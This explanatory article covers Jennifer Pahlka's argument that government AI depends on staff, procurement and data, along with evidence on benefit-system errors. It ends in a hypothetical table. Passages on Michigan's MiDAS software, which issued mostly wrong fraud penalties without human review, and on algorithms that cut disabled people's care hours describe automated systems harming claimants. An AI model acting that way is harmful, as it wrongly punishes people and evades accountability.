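# Jennifer Pahlka on government adoption of AI for public services

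## Jennifer Pahlka and her work on government technology

Jennifer Pahlka is an American writer and government reformer. She founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brings in technologists to work on public problems, and helped start the US Digital Service, a team of engineers and designers inside the federal government. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) is about why public programs so often go wrong after the law has passed. Since January 2024 she has applied its argument to artificial intelligence. She argues that whether AI improves public services depends mostly on agencies' staff, data, money and purchasing rules, and much less on how tightly anyone restricts its use.

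Her central term is state capacity, which Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. The term applies whatever the goals are. If a legislature votes for a food benefit, generous or meager, state capacity determines whether the intended recipients get the right amount on time. Pahlka thinks state capacity has declined across the advanced democracies. Her examples are the response to Covid-19 and the country's struggle to build the green infrastructure that Congress has legislated for.

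### From Code for America to California's unemployment office

Pahlka founded Code for America in 2009, by the Niskanen Center's account, and spent ten years with it as executive director and adviser, according to CityLab's *Jennifer Pahlka*. Fortune (2025) describes how the organization redesigned the online application for California's food assistance program, which once had one of the lowest participation rates in the country. The old application took 45 minutes and required a computer, while the new one could be finished on a phone in under 10 minutes. A shorter form makes it easier to apply but does little for the decision that follows, and much of Pahlka's later work concerns what happens inside the agency after people submit the form.

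In 2013 she became deputy chief technology officer of the United States under President Obama and began creating the US Digital Service. Progress was slow until healthcare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance, failed at its launch that autumn. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, an interview from the first half of 2026, she says she doubts the service would have come about without that crisis. The Niskanen Center's profile credits her with a significant part in rescuing the site, but she says other people did that work while she was setting up the service, and "we retroactively claimed credit for it." The service still exists. DFD's *5 questions for Jennifer Pahlka* (2025) notes that it is now the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group.

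She also spent four years on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, under Obama and then Trump. There she contributed to a report on how the military buys software. Pahlka (2024) repeated one of its precepts to the Senate in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*. The precept, "Software is never done," means that a system needs a standing team for as long as anyone uses it.

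Pahlka most often returns to her work in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had put millions out of work and she joined the effort to rescue California's unemployment insurance. She says nobody at the 5,000-person agency understood how its computer systems worked as a whole. She told ChinaTalk that anyone who has seen such failures up close ends up going "upstream", to the laws, budgets and hiring rules that produce them. She also helped found US Digital Response, which gives governments volunteer technical help.

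### How a benefit reaches a person

Most public benefits in the United States pass through more than one government, and usually one or two companies, before they reach people. Unemployment insurance, which makes temporary payments to people who have lost a job, dates to the Social Security Act of 1935. Congress sets the framework, each state legislates benefit amounts and conditions within it, and a state agency runs the program. Congress and the Department of Agriculture set most of the eligibility rules for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food. The federal government pays most of the cost, and the states take and decide applications. Medicaid, the public health coverage for people with low incomes, divides the work similarly but leaves states more room to vary who qualifies.

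A laid-off worker files a claim, usually online. The agency confirms her identity, looks up her past wages and establishes why she left the job, which commonly means asking the employer. It then decides whether she qualifies and for how much, a decision called a determination. If she qualifies, payments begin, and she has to certify at regular intervals that she is still out of work and looking. If the agency turns her down, she can appeal and wait for another decision. People on SNAP and Medicaid also have to prove their eligibility again at renewal.

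The agency's backlog consists of the applications, claims and appeals it has not yet decided. A person whose case is in the backlog has received neither the money nor a refusal they could contest.

Rules govern each of these steps, and they accumulate. New Jersey's unemployment program has 7,119 pages of active regulations, Pahlka told ChinaTalk, and in California she encountered close to 10,000. A claims processor there who had been at the agency for 17 years called himself "the new guy" because he was still learning the job. Page counts are a crude measure, since an ordinary claim presumably involves only a small part of the rules, but his remark suggests that the work takes years to learn. This makes it hard to train new staff quickly in a crisis, when unemployment claims can rise ten- or twentyfold. Some steps may also do little for the program's purpose. Pahlka gives the example of verifying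 the terms on which a person left their last job, and asks whether all that checking helps anyone back into work.

Contractors build and run most of the software that applies these rules. An agency typically writes its requirements, invites bids and hires the winner, so the people who know the code often work for the supplier. Mistakes in that code can have the same effect as an official decision. In Complex Systems' *Understanding government procurement, with Luke Farrell*, Farrell, a former US Digital Service engineer, discusses errors in software logic that wrongly removed children from Medicaid.

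Federal policy changes pass down the same chain. When Congress set work requirements for SNAP and Medicaid in its 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, every state had to turn the text into forms, notices, instructions for caseworkers and code. Code for America's *2025 Impact Report* describes a toolkit that the organization produced to help states do so. Pahlka appears to see the Medicaid requirements as a disagreement about the program's purpose, which better administration cannot settle. She regards them as a deliberate attempt to make the system work badly, a description their supporters would reject, and says that voters will have to undo them.

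Ramos (2026) reports in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, in part because the paperwork, eligibility checks and renewals are too hard. As recently as November 2026, Levinson (2026) reported in *Four ways agencies can enhance their public benefit infrastructure* that benefit systems were under-delivering and that states could do better, including by making better use of data.

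Pahlka also sees political harm. She cites the political scientist Joe Soss, who found that taking part in means-tested programs, those open only to people below a certain income, makes a person significantly less likely to vote. Clients judge government as a whole by their experience with the welfare office. Soss did that research in the 1990s. Pahlka extrapolates from it when she suggests that the same experience now feeds support for candidates who promise to tear down the administrative state.

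### The book and the fund

*Recoding America* grew out of this experience. When organizations fail, Pahlka writes in a passage that the Niskanen Center quotes, it is "generally not because the people in them are stupid or evil" but because they are responding to structures and incentives that outsiders do not see. She is now a senior fellow at that Washington think tank and at the Federation of American Scientists. She also writes a newsletter, *Eating Policy*, with Gabe Menchaca. In the summer of 2025, much of it dealt with clearing out old rules.

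Readers of the book told Pahlka that her ideas lacked a constituency. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which sets up philanthropic funds, suggested that she raise money to build one. This led to the Recoding America Fund, which opened in October 2025 with a target of $120 million over six years. FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest* names Arnold Ventures, Alta Futures and the Packard Foundation among the first backers. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc*, lists $500,000 for the fund and $150,000 for planning it. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, the fund had just under $40 million, and Pahlka expected to raise the rest over the next couple of years.

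Pahlka sits on the board. Anne Healy, an economist formerly at the US Agency for International Development, is chief executive, and the staff and advisers come from both parties. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on AI, both serve on the advisory council. The program has four aims:

- to help governments hire, manage and keep the right people, which means reforming the civil service;
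- to free those people for the right work by cutting procedure;
- to give them systems that suit the purpose, AI included;
- to replace long plans fixed in advance with cycles of testing and learning.

The fund makes grants to organizations that help governments, and it also gives states some direct support. Pahlka's most concrete example is North Carolina, where the legislature judged the state's personnel system unfit for purpose and asked the human resources director to propose a complete replacement. The fund has supported fellows working on the proposal.

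The fund started while DOGE was cutting the federal workforce, and the fund's leaders declined to attack DOGE. Pahlka wrote that DOGE was "moving the Overton window for the speed and scale of change", meaning that it was widening the range of reforms politicians will consider. She had been more critical that June in *Eating Policy*, where she argued that lasting change comes from changing rules and procedures, not just ignoring them. Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the fund but told FedScoop that people disagree about what the "right" people and the "right" work are, and that he wanted to hear which problems it would tackle. Robert Gordon, who runs the fund's work with the states, asked people to judge it by its results when it was in its second week.

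A year later the organization was called Recoding America. Blake (2026) reported in *Some Say America's Government Is Broken* that Aaron Lemon-Strauss joined as chief digital and AI officer in August 2026. He had previously run the program behind FAFSA, the application for federal student aid, after its disastrous relaunch. When he arrived at the Education Department, it had no job description for an engineer. By the time he left, it had hired 40 technologists, and the form had opened ahead of schedule more than once. That record closely fits the fund's thesis about staffing, though it belongs to the department rather than the fund.

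### Her position on AI

Pahlka told the Senate that Congress could constrain agencies heavily and still get the harms that cautious people fear, or order them to plunge into AI and still miss the benefits that optimists expect. The difference would lie in whether agencies had enough capable people, and whether those people were free to do their jobs. She calls her alternative to further orders and prohibitions "enablement": giving agencies staff, flexible money and discretion, removing obstacles, and judging them by results. She wants officials to use AI to propose much simpler rules, which legislators would then enact. She does not want it to steer through rules so tangled that no human can follow them. And she counts inaction as a risk in its own right, because the public is already waiting in backlogs and the gap between what companies and governments can do is widening. Her case rests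 on these statements:

- January 10, 2024: her testimony to the Senate homeland security committee sets out the argument for capacity and asks for changes in hiring, funding and purchasing.
- September 24, 2024: "AI meets the cascade of rigidity", which first appeared in the collection *The Digitalist Papers*, adds an account of how flexible rules harden as each layer of a bureaucracy reads them more strictly than the layer above.
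- February 2025: in the DFD interview she discusses what it would take to bring AI into government, and names feedback loops as an underrated idea.
- March 2025: Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* covers DOGE, the reform of government programs and what more general AI might change.
- February 5, 2026: in *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era*, an episode of The AI Policy Podcast, she talks about AI as a means for public servants to challenge antiquated practices and for policymakers to simplify regulations.
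- First half of 2026: she tells ChinaTalk that AI can rewrite a law but cannot get it passed, and that most governments have not adapted to the falling cost of writing software.

UX Magazine's *Friction is the feature* gives a small example of the uses she favors. People who want to remove the Internal Revenue Service's fax machines encounter the belief that a law forbids it, though nobody knows where to find that law. Pahlka doubts that the obstacle is a statute, and a language model could help staff check. Others who work on benefits, including Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, are warier of the enthusiasm for AI. Meyer objects to funders that insist on AI.

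Pahlka offers no general test for which uses of AI deserve strict safeguards. She wants agencies to have people who can tell which uses do, and the authority to act on that judgment. In the testimony she says that AI safety experts are better placed than she is to discuss constraints, but she calls President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI a reasonable balance and worries that agencies will apply it to harmless tools such as the software that reads handwriting on envelopes. In the essay she adds that government use of AI needs constraints and that loosening them too far would be a mistake.

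The essay also does not cover regulation of private-sector AI, since Pahlka's concern is "exclusively the use of AI within government operations". Yet she expects agencies to adopt commercial and open-source models and only very rarely to build their own, so they will depend on developers whose obligations she does not address.

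## Her case for building staff, procurement and data before AI

Pahlka traces the problem to a mistake that began in the 1960s and did most of its damage in the 1990s, when Amazon and Google were emerging. Leaders of both parties saw digital technology as a new set of tools to buy, so agencies treated software much as they treated pens, paper clips and vehicles. They became very skilled at procurement but hired few people who understood the technology they were buying. In her Senate testimony, Pahlka remarks that federal procurement now looks as specialized and mysterious to a layperson as the inside of an AI model. She says the government can clearly develop expertise in difficult fields but "just picked the wrong ones."

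California's unemployment agency was an extreme case. Pahlka found nobody there who understood the computer systems as a whole, though a few employees knew individual pieces. Far more knew the request for proposals for a new system, and by the summer of 2020 the agency had been working on that purchase for eleven years. When someone asks officials in this position what they would use AI for, Pahlka writes, most ask their vendors, and the talk turns to a new contract.

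### Why the old way of buying suits AI badly

An agency can inspect a truck on delivery and be fairly sure it will work much the same way next year, but an AI system needs testing for as long as anyone uses it. Pahlka cites research on medical AI which found that a system developed on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another hospital, or at the same one as its patients change. Her description of AI as "literally learning all the time" is too strong, since most models stay fixed between releases. But a single test at purchase is still inadequate, because the cases a model handles change and new versions replace old ones.

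She illustrates the problem with an earlier technology, cloud computing. Cloud customers rent capacity and pay for what they use, so they do not have to guess demand in advance. When Jez Humble, an early recruit to the federal technology team 18F, was trying to buy it, he brought the contracting officer a great deal of data but could not give the quantity the officer needed. He compared the cloud to gas for a car. After more than two hours, the officer explained how government contracting works: "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags."

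Humble did get his cloud services, but the purchase took far more effort than it should have, and the terms were worse than a private company would have had. The officer had wanted to help him, but the rules didn't allow for buying a service when nobody could know in advance how much of it would be needed. Vendors usually charge for language models by use too, so an agency buying one can face the same problem.

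The next obstacle is data. Pahlka told the senators that few agencies can say with confidence that they have sufficient rights to their own data, both in law and in practice. A contract may grant access, but the agency then discovers that its vendor charges extra for it and that the budget has no money for the fee. An agency that can't get its data can't supply an AI system with it or check whether the system treats people fairly. Pahlka expects AI to worsen vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is very expensive to leave. She does not explain how, but one way is that a supplier that holds the case records can tune and test a tool on them, while its competitors cannot.

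### Projects, products and their costs

The purchasing rules reflect how governments budget for software, which they mostly fund as a project. A few people spend a long time gathering requirements, writing a request for proposals and comparing bids. Staffing rises sharply when the winning contractor brings in its team. It falls again after a short period of user testing, when the system moves into "operations and maintenance", usually under a separate kind of appropriation. Users see the software late, when changing it is expensive.

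Under the product model, a small team, often inside the government, begins by studying the problem. It tests the riskiest parts first, for example whether two databases can exchange records, and shows prototypes to users from the start. The team grows slowly and stays after launch. Pahlka quotes her colleague Dave Guarino: "Google didn't lay everyone off after they put up search." Contractors usually take part, but a core internal team directs them.

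Pahlka showed the committee how spending on the two models changes over time. The project looks cheaper for the first few years, because its cost drops almost to nothing after launch while the product team still draws salaries. Project spending then spikes again as the agency seeks money to repair defects, replace outdated technology or meet needs that the original contract left out. Over a longer period the spikes grow, because some modernizations fail and the agency has to pay for another attempt.

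The arithmetic behind the comparison is simple, though Pahlka does not write it out. If a system costs P to build and m a year to maintain, and lasts T years before the agency must replace it, the project model costs an average of P/T + m a year. A standing team that costs c a year is cheaper if c < P/T + m. For example, a hypothetical $100 million system that lasts ten years and costs $5 million a year to maintain would cost an average of $15 million a year. Every failed replacement raises that figure. Pahlka told the committee that her own graphs are fictional, and she gives no measured comparison, so her claim that the product model costs less in the long run depends on how often agencies have to rebuild.

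Federal spending suggests, at least, that the upkeep is heavy. According to *The Legacy IT Trap* (Bafundo, 2026), the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on technology, and nearly 80 percent of that sustains aging systems. A product team also spends most of its money on software already in use, but it keeps improving that software, so a high share for existing systems is not necessarily a problem.

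### Whom to hire

A steady budget helps only if the agency can hire. Pahlka told the Senate in January 2024 that technology leaders were waiting to join the government and that hiring them could easily take nine months or longer. Agencies relied solely on a résumé review by a human resources generalist and applicants' ratings of their own skills for 90 percent of openly competitive federal job announcements. She said half of all hiring actions failed because managers often received a list with no qualified candidates and started over.

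In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in the Defense Digital Service's software, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. The human resources reviewer could not match the programming tools on his résumé to the official wording of the job description and rejected him in the first round. When the team intervened, someone advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and come back. He eventually got the job after increasingly senior officials stepped in. The US Digital Service and the federal personnel office have since piloted a process in which experts in the field assess applicants, and Pahlka reports that it has led to better hires.

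She does not think the government needs to match the million-dollar signing bonuses that AI companies offer. Those go to people who can develop and train models, whereas agencies will mostly use models that others have built. Agencies need people who understand a program well enough to see where a model would help and where it would only add cost. She therefore wants them to prioritize product managers, who decide what a service should do next, along with service designers and data engineers. She thinks many of the people finding new uses for AI have relatively modest technical skills and succeed because they know the problem and are curious.

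For the same reason, Pahlka had doubts about the chief AI officers that President Biden's 2023 order required at each federal agency. If nobody inside a benefits program knows enough to ask for AI, the officer has few projects to support and is left to approve purchases and write more guidance, which adds another layer of approval.

### Direct File and the student-aid form

Pahlka's main comparison of in-house teams with traditional contracting comes from 2024. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assembled an internal team that could build, measure and adjust quickly, and piloted Direct File, a free tool for filing federal taxes online. Of the users who answered its survey, 90 percent rated the experience excellent or above average and 86 percent said it had increased their trust in the agency. The Department of Education's student-aid office used traditional contracting for its new federal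 aid form, although it had the flexibility to do otherwise. The department botched the form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income from undocumented parents. Staff found the emails too late for some schools to prepare aid offers in time for students to enroll.

The comparison somewhat favors Direct File, because people chose to use the pilot, which covered a limited range of tax situations, while students who wanted federal aid had to use the form. The student-aid form has since recovered as the department hired its own technologists. The IRS opened Direct File to 25 states in 2025, but in November of that year it told the states that it would not offer the tool in the 2026 filing season. The agency's political leadership ended Direct File despite its capable team and satisfied users.

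### When software became cheap

In 2026, Pahlka extended her argument to agentic coding tools, which write, test and change software over many steps with limited human direction. In StateScoop's *States have a chance to finally fix their benefits systems*, she and Cass Madison of the Center for Civic Futures write that small state teams with AI tools could work out what a new policy requires, draft the code, test it and change a live system in days instead of months. If a state keeps a purchased system, the team could build dashboards on top of it or connect it to other systems. Pahlka and Madison say that companies are already replacing seven-figure service contracts with software they build themselves, but that American governments are not.

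Pahlka told ChinaTalk that agencies still pay vendors for people who write code, whether or not those people use AI, and that it will be decades before government pays less for software. For now she expects it to pay more. "We should be running a five-alarm fire," she said. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) explains why governments may not get the savings from AI. They rarely saved money when cloud computing became cheaper, because contractors did most of the work, budget rules often kept agencies from retaining what they saved, and spending deadlines encouraged agencies to spend their full budgets.

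It is hard to say how much cheaper the work becomes. Pahlka and Madison write that government staff in Singapore are seeing productivity gains "as great as 22x", but they name no source and do not say what the figure measures. The government's technology agency, GovTech Singapore, has published far smaller gains. In its pilot of coding assistants, *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024), developers worked 21 to 28 percent faster, though the pilot predated agentic tools. *From vibe coding to agentic engineering*, a later article by a GovTech engineering leader, reports twice as many merge requests, or sets of code changes submitted for review, at high AI use as at low use. The heavy users may have been more productive to begin with, and the writer cautions that merge requests measure activity, not value. A 22-fold gain is quite possible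 on a well-chosen task, but a state with decades-old benefit software can infer very little from it about its own prospects.

Still, cheap software changes the order of Pahlka's argument. In 2024 she put the workforce first, telling the Senate that AI could lighten the burden on public servants, "but not without the workforce we need." By 2026 AI had become one way to build capacity, since a state no longer has to wait for hundreds of hires when a handful of people with good tools can attempt work that once required a large contractor.

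AI can also help with the ignorance that Pahlka found in California. GovTech has built a tool, Graphiqode, that analyzes old code, maps how its parts depend on one another and extracts the rules buried in it. But an agency can use such a tool only on code it can access, and Pahlka and Madison note that states may not have access to the code they paid for. Agencies therefore now need rights to their code and data sooner than they need more staff.

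The GovTech writer also describes using an AI agent on code he had not touched in months. The agent found the right files, made the changes and ran the tests. He approved the result, then realized he did not really understand what had changed or why it worked. An agency could likewise end up with better software and still have nobody who knows how it works.

If AI lowers the price of building a system (P in the formula above), replacing it every few years becomes less wasteful, and the financial case for a standing team weakens unless the team becomes cheaper too. The stronger reason to keep the team would then be its knowledge of the program. Pahlka seems to agree, since in the ChinaTalk interview she put a functioning workforce at the base of her pyramid of what government needs. She has changed her view of how many people an agency must have before it starts and how soon it can start,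 but not of what those people need to know.

### What recent evidence adds

The best evidence that technical staff can make a large difference comes from ordinary software. When pandemic protections ended in March 2023, states had to renew Medicaid coverage for more than 90 million people. The law requires states to try an automatic, or "ex parte", renewal first, in which the agency confirms eligibility from data it already has, without asking the person for information. In July 2023, Oregon renewed 86 percent of cases this way, while Pennsylvania renewed less than 5 percent.

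In *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*, Luke Farrell describes how his six-person US Digital Service team went to help struggling states. The team worked with policy directors, caseworkers, technical staff and vendors to review the renewal rules as the software applied them and look for where eligible people dropped out. Some calculations annualized quarterly income by multiplying it by 12, which tripled a family's apparent income. Some rules denied children because their parents did not qualify. When a vendor said a change was impossible, the team's engineers could challenge this, and some changes that would have taken months took days.

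Farrell and four colleagues later compared California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin, which had received this help, with other states. They estimate that the team's work raised automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points and overall renewals by 7.7 points, and reduced denials for procedural reasons by 8.3 points. Farrell was evaluating his own team's work, and the analysis covers only four of the eight states the team visited. Lagging states might also have caught up without help, although the estimates account for state policies and trends. Even so, the effects are large for such a small team, and they appeared quickly, often within a month.

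This strongly supports Pahlka's view that agencies lack people who can read the code and challenge the vendor. It cannot show that such people would also make AI work, because nobody tried that. The states also borrowed this expertise from a federal team that, as Farrell notes, no longer exists in that form. He now urges states to hire their own technologists, with federal matching funds.

Money for permanent teams remains scarce. Bafundo (2026), in *The modernization gap*, reviewed all 50 states, interviewed 20 state officials and identified 22 states with a dedicated fund or formal program for modernizing technology. Some of these funds are permanent, but they generally pay for temporary projects, even though the services those projects support must continue. States often find millions to replace a system more easily than a few thousand dollars to learn why it no longer works. Bafundo was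 writing for the Niskanen Center, where Pahlka is a fellow, so he is not a neutral judge of the product model. His count also leaves out the kind of funding Pahlka favors, recurring budgets for permanent digital teams such as Pennsylvania's and New Jersey's. The federal government can also withdraw money midway through a project. Alms (2025), in *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states*, reported that the Labor Department had withdrawn grants from funds that Congress provided in 2021 because the grants no longer matched the department's priorities.

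Iowa, by contrast, is handing its daily technology operations to two providers and projects savings of more than half a billion dollars over a decade, according to GovTech's *Iowa Tech Overhaul Shifts State IT to Managed Service Model* (2026). If the projection holds, it will count against any general claim that governments save money by doing more themselves, but it would not refute Pahlka, who does not object to renting servers. The test will be whether Iowa keeps enough people who understand its programs to direct the two companies and, if necessary, replace them.

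Training existing staff is the quickest way to add skills, but its effect on services is still unknown. InnovateUS, which runs courses for public employees, has trained more than 250,000 people in AI, design and data analysis. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, published in October 2026, calls the findings on workers' confidence after training encouraging but leaves open whether residents get better service. It also mentions 175 Pennsylvania state employees trained to use ChatGPT, who estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. Saving time on drafting does not necessarily mean a faster decision for someone waiting on a benefit.

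Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found states advancing quickly on AI governance and experiments but more slowly toward wide use and measuring results. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed 33 states and territories about their AI officers. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that 97 percent of respondents had AI policies or guidance and 83 percent had a process for reviewing proposed uses. However, 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget, and 75 percent named insufficient staffing among their biggest challenges.

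These figures fit Pahlka's prediction that AI officers would review other people's proposals without the means to build much themselves. NASCIO concludes instead that the officers should have full authority to set and enforce statewide AI policy, which it says would reduce the burden on agencies. Only 44 percent can now set that policy on their own, and just over half can enforce it. A single clear standard might well reduce the burden, but it might also add the approval step Pahlka fears. To find out, states would have to record how long their reviews take and what problems they find.

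## Do safeguards on government AI prevent harm or block useful work?

Pahlka bases her fear that AI reviews will become barriers on what happened with older computer security rules. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act, agencies can choose from about 300 controls for protecting software and data. A competent team should choose the ones that suit its system and focus on implementing and testing them. In practice, Pahlka writes, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch, which adds months and sometimes years.

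Flexible rules can harden even when everyone involved acts sensibly, a process Pahlka calls the cascade of rigidity. Even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of managers, most of whom cannot judge which security controls matter. If they approve a shorter list of controls and hackers break in, the missing ones will look like negligence, whereas nobody is likely to blame them for a slow launch. Since a single refusal can stop the project, the team does everything on the list and has less time for the testing that would make the system secure.

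### From security rules to AI rules

President Biden's 2023 order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Pahlka discusses four of these, which required agencies to consult the public, study the effects on equity, let people appeal an AI system's decisions and let them opt out of its use. She finds all four reasonable on paper but expects them to work as "barricades".

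Her main example is the Postal Service, which has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. It has no sensible way to let people opt out, and switching the machines off until it had met every requirement would cripple the mail. In a case that actually happened, an official responsible for a healthcare data program told researchers that certain programs sending it data could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation. The mistake was eventually corrected.

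The postal example was hypothetical, and it became weaker in March 2024, when OMB's final memo limited the rules on rights to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Sorting mail is very unlikely to qualify. The draft had also implied that agencies must consider dropping a tool after "negative feedback", but the final version clarified that such feedback would not automatically end a project. Pahlka answers that a frightened reviewer will ignore the nuance. She may well be right, but her claim needs evidence of how reviewers behave, and the ban on algorithms is the only such incident in her essay.

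She had already made a more precise case in a letter to OMB, Stanford RegLab (2023), which she signed with five other specialists in benefits, law and data. They supported testing AI under real conditions. They asked OMB to treat software that digitizes documents or finds evidence differently from AI that makes determinations, to avoid duplicating existing appeals, and to compare a tool's bias with that of the current process. The distinction between kinds of software is the closest Pahlka comes to a rule for separating risky uses from safe ones. But it is not always clear, because a search tool that misses one medical record can determine the outcome of a disability claim.

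Equity studies show how safeguards can obstruct one another. Of 25 agencies that filed equity plans under an earlier Biden order, 21 reported serious problems getting the data. Pahlka blames much of this on privacy and paperwork laws that restrict what agencies may collect. Equity studies can be valuable when the data exist. Upturn, a civil rights group, notes that testing identified ways to reduce pronounced racial disparities in how the Internal Revenue Service selects people for audits.

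Pahlka's figure for how long consultation takes is much less well supported. She writes that federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, long enough for any AI tool to become obsolete. The number comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), for which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 16 rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008. They took from about one year to nearly 14, and GAO warned that they were not representative. All were major or otherwise significant, and GAO timed their whole development, of which public comment is one part.

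Other counts are shorter. The Cato Institute found a median of 13 months, while Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules. OMB's consultation on the AI memo was quicker still. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), comments were open from November 2 to December 5, 2023, and the final memo followed on March 28, 2024. An agency that ran a full rulemaking for every AI tool would lose years, but agencies can consult the public without one.

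### The risks of standing still

Pahlka accepts the need for constraints but expects agencies to drift toward too much caution. She wants guidance to acknowledge that "stasis has its own risks". Agencies can leave people in a backlog without having to write an impact assessment.

She also worries about the gap between public and private services. In 2024 she told the Senate that, according to the White House, only 2 percent of government forms were available online. She told ChinaTalk that AI had "blown wide open" the gap between how people get things done privately and what government demands of them. But unlike bank customers, people claiming unemployment benefits can't switch to another provider, which is a reason to want both faster service and stronger protection against mistakes.

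Her last argument is political. In *She co-founded the office that became DOGE. Now, she sees ‘irresponsible transformation.’* (Kwon, 2025), Pahlka says that governments that don't change responsibly and fast enough are "inviting irresponsible transformation". She agreed with DOGE that the government relies too heavily on contractors and needs its own technologists. But she objected to its indiscriminate cuts, and distinguished improving a computer system from illegally stopping payments that Congress had approved. DOGE's arrival after years of slow reform fits her warning, but it followed an election with many other issues, so we can't know whether faster reform would have prevented it.

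### What the SNAP figures count

The argument against keeping the current process depends on how bad that process is. Pahlka told the Senate that one in six determinations of SNAP eligibility is substantively wrong, and that the rate is 44 percent with procedural errors included. The 44 percent is the case and procedural error rate published by the Department of Agriculture (USDA), and it covers only cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits, not all eligibility determinations. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, staff broke procedure, the notice was unclear or the state acted late. The 44 percent therefore includes households that were rightly refused but received an unclear notice.

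Pahlka gave the committee no source for "one in six". The figure is probably the share of these denials and terminations in which the decision itself was wrong. If so, the failure is serious, but it does not affect a sixth of all applicants.

For households that do receive SNAP, the department measures the money that states overpay or underpay as a share of benefits. The two measures have moved little:

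| Measure | Fiscal 2023 | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in denials, terminations and suspensions | 44.52% | 43.81% (fiscal 2024) |
| Payment errors | 11.68% | 10.62% (fiscal 2025) |

The latest SNAP payment error rate amounts to $10.1 billion, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Announces FY 2025 State Payment Error Rates in SNAP*, but it does not measure fraud. Denial rates vary widely by state. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists 18 percent for Idaho and 82 percent for Georgia in fiscal 2024. Since states apply mostly the same federal rules, the spread suggests that administration matters a great deal, as Pahlka would expect.

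The penalties apply to only one of these measures, the payment error rate. From fiscal 2028, states with rates above 6 percent must pay at least 5 percent of benefit costs, Grocery Dive reports. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out that Congress abolished performance bonuses in 2018, so states now face penalties for payment errors but get no reward for giving eligible people access. A state that bought an AI tool to reduce payment errors could lower its error rate while wrongly refusing more people.

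### When automation went wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much damage a system can do when an agency has incentives to overuse it. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used software called MiDAS to find fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' and sometimes spread a worker's earnings over weeks in which she had earned nothing. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they did not reply, it could automatically issue a fraud finding, which carried a penalty of four times the disputed money.

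The state later reviewed the findings. The software had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong.

Other failures involved simpler technology. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes how Indiana replaced caseworkers' interviews for Medicaid and SNAP with online forms and a call center. Inexperienced staff could not handle the complex calls or the millions of pages of documents, and denials rose by 50 percent. In Idaho and Arkansas, algorithms drastically cut disabled people's hours of home care without explanation, until courts ruled the programs illegal.

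Michigan's case supports Pahlka's emphasis on competence over more rules. The state already had a constitutional duty to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their money, and anyone who had checked a hundred of the software's findings by hand would have seen that most were wrong. But fraud penalties brought the agency money, so it had little reason to check, and more skilled staff would not necessarily have changed that. A rule requiring human review would have helped, though the 44 percent error rate shows that review achieves little when the reviewers are careless or lack the facts.

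Idaho is a harder case for Pahlka. Its health department built the software in-house, as she often recommends, then refused to explain it, claiming it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs needed enforceable rights to challenge the cuts.

The Roosevelt Institute also doubts that human oversight can do what policies rely on it to do. People tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, and an agency that buys AI to save time will probably press its reviewers to work quickly. The institute draws on the scholar Ben Green to argue that oversight rules can leave workers responsible for the failures of systems they did not choose.

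Both libertarian and left-leaning groups want government to be accountable for its use of AI. At the libertarian Reason Foundation, Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability for agencies and their vendors. At the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog, Brown (2026) goes further in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government*, arguing that AI is making government less transparent and accountable under leaders who oppose democracy. Pahlka's remedy of giving agencies more discretion and better technology assumes that they broadly want to serve the people who depend on them. If Brown is right about the leaders, that remedy could make matters worse.

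Her claim about excessive caution has critics even at the Federation of American Scientists, where she is a senior fellow. The Federation's paper *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) finds that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and skip the question of whether to use it at all. Agencies probably err toward both caution and haste, depending on what their leaders fear and what they stand to gain.

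### An illustration with 100,000 applications

Suppose a state receives 100,000 applications, 80,000 of them from eligible people, and 8,000 of those eligible people have irregular earnings, such as pay from seasonal or gig work.

| | Current process | AI-assisted process |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a decision | 60 days | 20 days |
| Eligible people wrongly denied | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Of these, people with irregular earnings | 400 | 2,000 |
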